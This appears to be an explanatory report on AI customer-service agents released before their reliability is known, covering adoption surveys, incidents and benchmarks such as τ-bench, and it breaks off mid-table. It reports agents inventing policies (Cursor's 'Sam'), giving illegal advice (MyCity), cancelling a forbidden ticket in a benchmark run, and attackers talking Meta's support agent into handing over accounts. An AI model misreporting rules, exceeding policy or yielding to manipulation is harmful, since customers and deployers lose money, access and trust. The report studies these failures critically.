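# Premature release of AI agents into customer service and consumer products: risks, precedents and safeguards

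## What is an AI support agent, and when is its release premature?

An AI support agent is software that deals with a company's customers by means of a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce text of its own. Some support agents only answer questions. Others also act for the customer: they change a delivery address, say, or pay back the price of a broken kettle. Companies run them in chat windows, over email and on the phone, where a customer used to meet either a person or a menu of fixed options. (Call centres have long called their human staff "agents" as well, which makes surveys of the field confusing to read.)

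The concern is that a company that wants to save money may put a support agent in charge of refunds or billing disputes before it knows how often the agent gets them wrong. The agent's wrong answers read much like its right ones, so errors can pile up unnoticed. Some errors can't be reversed, such as when an agent cancels the wrong seat on a full flight and another passenger buys it.

### Chatbots, agents and assistants

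A scripted chatbot follows paths that a developer wrote in advance. The customer clicks "returns", then "damaged item", and gets the text for that branch. The script is rigid, but it can't make up a policy. An answer-only agent writes its own replies, usually after searching the company's help pages, but can't change anything in the company's systems. An acting agent is connected to those systems and can issue the refund itself. Companies also give language models to their employees as assistants. The model drafts the reply or finds the order, and the employee decides what to send, so the employee has a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the customer.

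Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe the support agents they built at the digital bank Nubank. They distinguish workflows from agents by whether the developer or the model controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, the developer fixes the order, even if a language model does some of the work. In an agent, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it finishes the task, fails, or needs something more from the customer. Real systems mix the two, and Nubank's agents include compliance checks that the model can't skip. But wherever the model picks the next step, nobody can list in advance every path a conversation might take, which makes an agent more useful than a script but also much harder to test.

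An agent that only answers questions can cause a customer to lose an entire claim by giving the wrong deadline, although agents that can take actions carry the more obvious risk.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that the kettle she got on Tuesday is cracked and to ask for a refund. Her request passes through most of the parts that Gupta and colleagues describe, though their cases concern bank cards and debts.

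The system first has to establish who the customer is and which records she may see. The model then receives her message as part of a much longer text that includes instructions on its role and limits, the shop's staff procedures rewritten as ordered steps, some reply templates, a description of each tool, and a scratchpad of what the conversation has established so far. It has to infer from all this what she wants. If it mistakes her message for a warranty question, it starts the wrong procedure, and every later step can be wrong even if it runs without errors.

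Next it searches the policy pages for the shop's rule on damaged goods. The search may return last year's version, or nothing useful. A language model can write a fluent answer anyway, and the customer may then read about a 60-day refund window that the shop never offered. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination.

Next, the agent has to find her order. She has bought two kettles this year, and the agent may pull up the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues try to limit such errors through the design of the tools. Each tool returns only the fields the model needs, because a raw database reply can hold dozens of internal fields and the model may use an irrelevant one. Where a task needs two lookups in a fixed sequence, they enforce the sequence in ordinary code rather than relying on the model to follow it.

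The model can't move money by itself. It writes a structured request, with an order number and an amount, and a separate program carries that out through the shop's payment system. The amount may be wrong, or the policy may not allow a refund at all. If the payment system is slow to respond, the model has no confirmation that the refund went through and may send the request again. Unless the tool recognises the repeat, the customer gets her money twice. Gupta and colleagues require every tool that acts to be "idempotent", meaning that a second identical call has no further effect. They also let the agent confirm an outcome only after the tool has reported success, because an agent can just as easily tell a customer that a refund is on its way when none has been made.

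Last, the agent either replies or makes a handoff, which transfers the conversation to a human employee. At Nubank, low confidence triggers the handoff, and the employee is supposed to get the whole conversation so that the customer doesn't have to start again. An agent can fail to hand off when it should. If the customer mentions that the cracked kettle scalded her son, the shop would want a person to deal with it. An agent that refunds $40 and closes the case has failed badly, even though it followed the refund procedure exactly.

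Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of these five steps succeeded 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole request would succeed only about 90% of the time. To find out later which step failed, the shop needs a record of the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of its steps, including each call to a company system and its result.

### Who stands behind the conversation

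That one exchange usually involves several companies. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the language model. A vendor such as Salesforce or Intercom turns a model into a support product and sells it. The deployer, in this case the kettle shop, connects the product to its orders and payments, decides what the agent may do, and releases it to customers. The customer has no say in these choices and often can't tell which companies are involved. Some firms fill two of the roles. Nubank, for example, built its own agents, so it is both vendor and deployer.

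Because the developer and the shop do different work, they also know different things. The developer has tested the model on many tasks, but hardly on this shop's returns policy. The shop knows the policy but did not train the model.

Customers have begun to use AI agents of their own. These consumer agents compare prices, fill baskets or book tables for the shopper. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 58% of those who use generative AI had already had it complete a task for them. Customers with a service problem were about three times as likely to turn to an outside AI tool as to the company's own chatbot. But in a smaller survey of US consumers, Gartner found that at most 11% would let AI make the buying decision, even for things like household supplies. Consumer agents can also get the item, date or amount wrong, and they may be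 spending the customer's money at a shop that never chose to deal with them.

### Containment and resolution

Two of the measures deployers use to judge support agents are easy to confuse. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share in which it was solved.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customer conversations and 700 never reach an employee, so containment is 70%. The agent solves the problem in 450 of these, and in the other 250 the customer leaves with a wrong answer or gives up. Employees solve 270 of the remaining 300, which brings resolution to 72%. The shop then hides the button for reaching a person, and 200 of the 300 customers who needed an employee never reach one. If the agent can't help those 200, and employees still solve 90% of the cases they get, containment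 rises to 90% and resolution falls to 54%, but a dashboard that shows only containment would show an improvement.

Those 200 customers are in a "doom loop", a cycle of unhelpful automated replies with no way to reach a person. Each one who gives up and closes the window counts as contained. In Gartner (2026), 87% of customers said that a company using generative AI for service must offer a way to reach a human.

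Gupta and colleagues use a stricter measure, the self-service rate, which counts needs resolved without escalation to a person. A company can usually raise its satisfaction scores by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to employees, but this lowers its self-service rate. A high score on either measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other, and a company that wants to look good can choose which one to publish.

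### Three conditions for release

A release is premature if the deployer does not yet know the agent's failure rate on real requests, cannot detect failures in time, or cannot undo their effects.

- **The failure rate.** A shoe shop tests its agent on requests that its own staff made up, then opens it to every customer. Staff read all the conversations the same evening and can correct any refund. They will catch the errors and put them right, but on opening day they have no idea whether to expect five or five hundred.
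- **Detection.** A phone company knows from a trial with real customers that its agent misstates the cancellation fee in 2% of cases, and it would gladly repay anyone who lost money. But no one reviews the conversations, and a customer who believed the wrong figure has no reason to complain. The company knows how many such customers there are and can't say who they are.
- **Undoing the effects.** A ticket seller knows that its agent cancels the wrong booking once in 500 requests, and an alarm goes off within the hour. By then someone else has bought the seats to a sold-out concert. Switching the agent off protects the next customer and does nothing for this one.

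The definition sets no limit on the failure rate. An agent that fails one time in twenty may be ready if the deployer knows the figure, spots the failures and can repair them. Whether that rate is good enough also depends on the stakes. Gupta and colleagues point out that a single wrong action at a bank can cause a large loss. The same agent can therefore be ready for parcel tracking but premature for refunds.

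"Real requests" is the hard part of the first condition, because a deployer can't fully meet it without some exposure to real customers. Practitioners limit this exposure by starting small. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Emily Potosky advises companies to begin with a few targeted uses, test them under real operating conditions, and expand only when the results are reliable.

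### How common the agents are in late 2026

The share of customer service organisations that use AI agents rose from 39% to 66% in a year, according to Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey of 3,075 customer service professionals in March and April 2026. Salesforce sells such agents, and in these figures a firm with one small pilot counts the same as a firm that sends every call through an agent.

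Extensive use looks much less common. *The 2026 Customer Service Transformation Report* (2026) from Intercom, which also sells support agents, found that 82% of senior leaders said they had invested in AI for customer service during 2025, while only 10% had it fully integrated and working at scale. Gartner found that customers' use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, and that many of those chatbots still mainly answer questions. Most companies probably now have an agent somewhere, but far fewer are likely to let one take actions such as issuing refunds. The number that do is growing, though nobody seems to have a good count.

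In a survey of 199 service leaders in April and May, Gartner (2026) found that AI spending had risen 38% while total service budgets grew 2%, with leaders shifting funds away from labour and overhead. Staff cuts have been modest so far. Gibson reports that of 275 leaders Gartner surveyed in July and August, 21% had reduced their human workforce because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Another Gartner figure shows that 7% had already rehired people after earlier cuts, though the published figures don't show whether these leaders are among the 21%. An agent can hand a customer over only if an employee is available, so a company that cuts staff before it knows its agent works reliably loses its fallback.

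Reported success depends heavily on the question asked. Salesforce found that 70% of organisations with AI agents saw "measurable value" within 60 days, but in Gartner's summer survey just 4% had got the return they expected from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*). Some value within two months is a low bar, while the return a company hoped for when it signed the contract may be very high. Buyers know that the technology is unreliable. Futurum Group's *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?* ranks customer support first among the uses of generative AI, at 56% of 820 respondents, and 55% named reliability and hallucination as their top challenge.

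### Forrester's forecast for 2026

On 28 October 2025 the research firm Forrester (2025) predicted that AI self-service would erode customer trust at a third of brands in the coming year. It argued that pressure to cut costs would lead companies to deploy chatbots and virtual agents "prematurely", and in settings where they were unlikely to succeed. It did not define "prematurely". Forrester's *Predictions 2026* (2025) puts the figure at three in ten firms and makes the prediction testable by forecasting that these firms' Total Experience Scores, which combine ratings of the brand and its service, would stay flat or decline.

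Forrester (2026) published the new scores in June. Of 375 brands, 41% improved, 56% were flat and 3% declined. If harm means a visible decline, 3% is far below the forecast of a third. Taken literally, the forecast also covers flat scores, which brings the total to 59%, almost twice the forecast. But flat scores are common and can have causes unrelated to a brand's chatbot, so they are weak evidence of harm.

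The narrower index, which covers only customer experience, is slightly less positive. In Forrester's *Have We Turned The Corner On CX Quality?* (2026), scores rose for 26% of North American brands and fell for 7%, while in Asia Pacific they rose for only 7% and fell for 19%. Neither index isolates AI self-service, and Forrester finds it difficult to pinpoint what drove the gains. A brand's average can rise even while its support agent frustrates a minority of customers. The scores also came out in June, halfway through the year. The forecast therefore remains unconfirmed, and the best available data are weak evidence against its stronger reading.

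At the same time, in its *Predictions 2026* for customer service departments, Forrester made the more hopeful prediction that one in four brands would see a 10% rise in successful simple self-service by the end of 2026. Both forecasts can be true, because an agent that handles parcel tracking well can still mishandle a billing dispute. Sugue (2026) reports in *Forrester warns AI costs will cut B2C marketing plans* that Forrester expects customer experience staffing to grow by 20% in 2027 after "overzealous" cuts. The new jobs would be for data scientists, language engineers and designers of AI experiences, so this growth won't by itself bring back phone staff.

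## What has gone wrong when such agents met customers?

Individual cases show more than Forrester's scores do about how support agents fail and how their mistakes harm customers. Most of the well-documented cases involve systems that only answered questions, and the most detailed record comes from a dispute over two plane tickets.

### Misstated policies

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot said customers could still get the discount after travelling if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal,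 describes what followed.

The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not grant the discount after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply, so speaking to a person didn't correct the mistake either.

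Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight home, and applied for the discount on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The two sides exchanged emails all winter, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", but pointed to the link and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer.

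Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

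Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

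The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the "Bereavement travel" page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada also cited its tariff, its standard contract terms, but this defence failed because the airline described the terms without filing a copy.

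Rivers then calculated that Moffatt would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate, for two fares of $380 plus taxes and charges. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he believed Moffatt had paid and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.

The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the case, describes it as an incremental step in a body of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. A company that files its contract terms, which Air Canada did not do, might also fare better.

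The case is even weaker as evidence about AI, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script. Rivers's reasoning applies whichever kind of chatbot it was, but the case can't show that a language model invented a policy.

In April 2025, an AI support agent for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, invented a company policy. Cursor's maker, the start-up Anysphere, used AI to answer support emails. Programmers had begun to find that Cursor logged them out when they moved from one computer to another, and one of them asked support about it. According to eWeek, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that the logouts were intentional, because Cursor was designed for one device per subscription as "a core security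 feature".

According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the reply sounded official and the customer did not suspect that software had written it. Other users read about it on Reddit and took it as confirmation that the rules had changed. The supposed change mattered a good deal to the many programmers who use several machines every day. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists subscription cancellations among the reported results. Anysphere apologised. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, presented the episode as a warning to companies that consider replacing workers with automation.

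The logouts were real, so the false explanation fitted what customers had experienced and was hard to doubt. Customers also had no correct page to compare it with, unlike in the Air Canada case. The error came out quickly because the same fault hit many customers at once and they had a forum where they could complain. If the bot had made up a rule about one customer's invoice, probably nobody else would have heard of it.

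### Wrong advice on law and health

In October 2023 New York City released a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" drawn from more than 2,000 of its web pages. Reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it ordinary business questions and published the results on 29 March 2024. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told them employers could take their workers' tips, which is illegal; shops could refuse cash, which city law forbids; and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is allowed only in rare circumstances. It also did not give the correct minimum wage.

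Any harm from these answers would mostly have fallen on people other than those who asked. If a café owner takes a cut of the tips on the chatbot's advice, the waiters lose money and have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. The reporters showed what the chatbot told people, but it is much harder to find out how many owners acted on it.

The officials in charge had known of the risk. At a panel discussion that same March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, cited the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He said the city could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". Rakesh Malhotra, whose firm Nuvalence had worked on the tool with Kim's office, told the same panel that people should be careful about how they roll out such systems and should "expect some bumps".

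The city left the chatbot online after the exposure. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams conceded its answers were "wrong in some areas" but promised to fix it and end up with the best chatbot system in the world. His chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that had also started out with errors. The city added a more prominent warning to the page, telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

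Adams had a point when he argued that such a system needs real-world experience to improve, but the city could have gathered that experience from a few hundred volunteers, with a lawyer reading the answers, rather than from every business owner who visited the page. It was also hard to tell whether the fixes worked. The chatbot could give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer was little proof that a fault had been repaired. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord fails to make repairs, it answered with a flat "no". The Markup asked it the same question twice, in identical words, and both answers were drastically different from the one the lawyer had received.

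The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes the chatbot's shutdown. The city had improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone. The test lasted more than two years, and for 22 months of it the city knew from published reports that the chatbot was advising people to break the law.

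The chatbot was a small part of the MyCity project. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity and managed it poorly. The audit assessed the project and its contracts rather than the quality of the chatbot's answers.

The failure of Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, began with a software update. Behavioural health researchers helped to create Tessa in 2018 with grant funding, according to Gizmodo. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it free from February 2022 as a programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy, Entrepreneur reports. The version the researchers tested could send only replies that people had written in advance. They chose this design because they knew AI "isn't ready for this population", one of them explained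 (WYSU, 2023).

In May 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, where staff and volunteers answered calls, and direct people to the chatbot Tessa. Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* notes that the staff had recently voted to unionise. Within days of the announcement, Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder activist, posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her dieting advice. AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* reports that it had told people to cut calories and measure their body fat. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried Tessa and got similar advice. Many people could read such advice without harm, but she thought it could make an eating disorder worse.

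NEDA had decided to close its helpline and replace it with the chatbot Tessa. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the plan.

NEDA and its vendor, Cass, disagree about how this happened. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR that his company had added a question-and-answer feature during a "systems upgrade" in 2022. The feature used generative AI, so it could write new replies, and Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. Michigan Public (2023) reports both statements. NEDA went further in its statement to Cheddar, saying that its arrangement with the vendor did not allow any generative programming.

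Either the charity did not know what kind of system it was offering to vulnerable people, if Thompson is right, or it had agreed to the change without understanding it, if Rauws is right. In both cases, the public was using a different version of Tessa from the one the researchers had tested. Cass made the update in 2022 and Maxwell posted at the end of May 2023, so the update must have been in place for at least five months by then.

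### Opening the account to the wrong person

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could take actions itself and was meant to help users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). By the start of June, the news site 404 Media had found that strangers were getting the assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts, including some prominent ones.

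Meta's data breach notification letter put the number of "potentially compromised" accounts at 20,225, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026), but that figure does not establish how many the attackers took over. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, also puts the number above 20,000. The attackers sold some of the stolen account names. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta has fixed the fault, which affected accounts without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

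It is less clear how long the support agent kept handing accounts to strangers. Tech Times puts it at six weeks, which is already a long time, while Whittaker writes of months. Tangermann also reports several months, but that account relies on messages in the hackers' own chat groups, and hackers may exaggerate.

In the refund example, the system first had to establish who the customer was. Meta's system failed at this task, though everything after it may have run smoothly. According to Tech Times, the support system skipped a verification step, which suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the software around the language model. A fixed check there could have stopped a request however persuasive it was, while a more capable model would not necessarily have helped. The victims were not part of the conversation, so a successful attacker would have looked like a satisfied customer, and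 the case would have counted as resolved.

### Customers who can't reach a person

Some agents tell customers nothing false but still harm them by making it hard to reach an employee. In June 2026 Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the US phone company Verizon, told a technology conference that AI would replace a large percentage of its customer care workforce. Under his plan, AI handles simple tasks such as password resets, and employees with AI tools take the harder ones. But PhoneArena's *Verizon wants to do more of what customers hate and employees dread* quotes a customer who had persuaded the AI to transfer him to an employee and was still waiting more than 24 hours later. Late that month Verizon launched a service programme called Project 624 and again promised that employees would handle difficult cases, but PhoneArena's *Verizon gives customers another reason to be angry* reports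 that many subscribers complained they had mostly dealt with AI.

The evidence behind these complaints is thin. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail) is based on one Reddit thread. A customer had disputed a representative's explanation of a connection problem, and received a live chat reply that praised her for "an excellent catch" and agreed with her completely. She recognised the style of ChatGPT. She may well have been talking to a bot, but an employee with an AI assistant could have sent the same reply, and Verizon's plan gives employees such assistants.

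PhoneArena retold another Reddit user's story, in which Verizon wrongly billed the customer about $500 for equipment already returned, then cut off the phone when the bill went unpaid. Because of the debt, the phone system would not connect the customer to an employee. The only official route left was online chat, but the customer had no internet access. The customer finally got through by pretending to have a technical problem. An employee quickly confirmed the mistake, removed the charges and restored the service, but the customer left Verizon anyway.

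If the story is accurate, this is a doom loop, but AI may have played only a small part in it. An old-fashioned phone menu could just as well enforce a rule against connecting callers who have unpaid bills. The loop arose because nobody had planned for a customer whose debt was the company's mistake.

In *AI and the Empathy Gap*, a survey by Verizon's business division, 47% of consumers named the same top annoyance with AI service. PhoneArena's *Verizon customers rejoice* identifies it as being unable to reach a human. A similar share of executives said it was the main complaint they receive. The survey covers consumers in general, so it doesn't show whether Verizon's own service is better or worse than others'.

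A case from the autumn of 2026 is better documented, because two news organisations interviewed the customer and questioned Meta. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on their reports. On 24 September, Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, found that Meta had shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts, one of them 20 years old. She appealed, and within minutes learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. It never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to get the accounts back, but only AI chatbots responded, and they could not resolve the problem. Meta did not directly answer The Canadian Press's questions, but pointed the agency to a blog post about its support services, which included the March news about the AI assistant.

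The reports don't establish why Meta imposed the ban, so it may have had good grounds. But a customer banned by mistake would have met the same chatbots and the same closed case. Shoppers can have this problem too. In October, Foran (2026) reported in *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon* that a regular Amazon customer in Mississauga could no longer place orders. She blamed a "technical glitch", and when she tried to find out more she met chatbots.

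An agent that cannot reverse a decision can only repeat it or apologise for it. Giving it that power risks the agent using it when it shouldn't, as the stolen Instagram accounts show. Handing the customer over to an employee avoids both problems but costs money.

When New York City's consumer agency proposed rules for customer service in October, one resident described having to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message about a prescription. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, notes that the resident did not insist on a direct line to a human and would have settled for a voicemail inbox. The comment is anonymous and nobody has checked it, but it describes a failure that could have left a customer without medicine even though the system gave no wrong answer.

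### What case reports can establish

One good case report is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Cursor's agent made up a policy, so no deployer can assume that its own agent won't. The best reports also explain how the failure happened, which is more useful because a company can then look for the same weakness in its own system. For example, a charity that has read about Tessa can ask its vendor to announce every update and can repeat its tests after each one.

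Case reports don't show how often an agent fails. A screenshot of a bot giving a customer a false refund rule looks the same whether this happens in one conversation out of fifty or one out of a million. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but Gizmodo reports that Maxwell herself pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many of them got the harmful advice. Rivers did not need to decide how many other travellers had read about the 90 days. The reporters who tested MyCity rightly picked questions on which a wrong answer would matter, so their results don't represent the average conversation. Only Meta published a count of those affected, and it did so in a breach notification, which a company usually doesn't have to send when it misquotes a cancellation fee.

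The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023) keeps a running list of AI errors and tracks "the worst offenders". Editors prefer stories that are funny or shocking, ideally with a screenshot. If a phone company's agent overstated a fee by $15 to 100,000 customers and they all paid, probably none of them would call a newspaper, even though they would lose $1.5 million in total, nearly two thousand times what the tribunal awarded Moffatt.

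The selection can also make companies look worse than they are. Companies seldom announce faults that they find and fix quickly themselves, and routine successes, such as tracking a parcel correctly, go unreported. The fact that an outsider was the first to notice the trouble in the Air Canada, Cursor, MyCity and Tessa cases is therefore weak evidence that deployers hardly monitor their agents.

The false answers in these cases date from 2022 to 2025. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a current agent might get most of the MyCity questions right. The complaints from 2026 are mostly about a missing identity check, an appeal that no person would hear, and a phone line that would not connect instead. A better model won't fix those problems by itself, because they depend on what the deployer lets the agent do and on whether anyone is there to take over.

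## How reliable are the agents when they are tested?

Researchers measure how often agents fail by giving them invented customers and problems and having a program grade the results. The best-known benchmark, or standard test, for customer service is τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user"). Sierra, a company that builds support agents, launched it in June 2024.

### How a customer-service benchmark works

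*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up two imaginary companies, a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools for looking up or changing records. The agent also gets a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules and will reject, for instance, a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. For example, the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent must work out the free allowance from the passenger's membership and cabin class.

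A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent. In one task it plays Mei Davis, whom the instruction describes as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, because exchanging the bed and chair would save only $41.64.

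When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, however the conversation went. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times, rewriting the instructions until they found no ambiguity left.

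Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the grading can miss policy violations. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes.

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's.

### Succeeding every time

A support agent meets the same request again and again, so it matters whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it the next time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k: the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. (Programmers use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, where a test can pick out the version that works, but a customer doesn't get eight refunds to choose from.)

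To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A task's contribution to pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2.

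Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time on average. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, so its pass^8, the probability that it succeeds at the same task eight times in a row, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The other consistently solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

If all ten kinds of request are equally common, both agents fail 100 customers in every 1,000, but the steady agent is much easier to deploy safely. A few test runs show which kind of request it can't handle, and the deployer can send all requests of that kind straight to an employee. The deployer can't do this with the erratic agent, because it may fail on any request, and a successful test is little evidence that it will succeed when the next customer asks for the same thing. The deployer would have to check every conversation or find the failures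 afterwards. However, until someone notices the steady agent's problem, it fails every customer who makes the tenth kind of request, even if they try again.

GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on about 25% of the shop's tasks (its pass^8 score). If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been only about 2%, so some of the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. But a deployer in 2024 could still have relied on it for only about a quarter of the tasks.

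### Scores in late 2026

A successor, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025. OpenRouter, which passes its clients' requests to models from many developers, runs the airline part continuously. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranking of 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 leads with 80.0%. The tasks and the simulated customer have changed since 2024, so this isn't strictly comparable with GPT-4o's 35%, but the improvement is large.

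The top ten entries lie within two percentage points of each other, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old, and newer models haven't overtaken it. This suggests the last 20% has as much to do with the test as with the models. OpenRouter acknowledges that the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, or reveals its hidden instructions. It also acknowledges that an agent that correctly tells a customer she has saved "$23,552.50" fails if the program is searching for "23553".

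Other flaws in the tests inflate the agents' scores. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that refused every request, or sent every customer to a human, would pass all of these tasks. In one of them, a passenger wants to cancel a cheap ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, looked up the booking and correctly refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a refund of $208.

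Agents score much lower when they have to find the rules first. In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds a bank whose rules are spread over a large collection of internal documents. Many real companies are more like this bank than like the airline with its single policy document. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Sierra called the banking test "far from solved", with about 63 points still to gain, so the best score then was around 37%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The newest models may be missing from that ranking because Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index in September, but leading models from 2026 fail about half of these tasks.

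τ³-bench also tests agents that talk on the phone. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, wrote in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that don't reason at length before answering. Those are not the strongest text models, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a score from a chat window carries over to a phone line.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a broader test from Salesforce's research department, has nineteen kinds of task from sales, customer service and price quotation, for both business customers and consumers. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when a task took a single exchange, but only 35% when it took several. They did best at carrying out set workflows, where the top agents succeeded more than 83% of the time in a single exchange. Models have improved a lot since, so these success rates are out of date. The 23-point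 drop from single to multiple exchanges is more informative, because customers seldom put everything the agent needs into their first message.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A deployer can't learn from an average score whether an agent fails at random, whether it can detect its own failures, or how much damage it does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry deal with these questions. They derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

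| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task |
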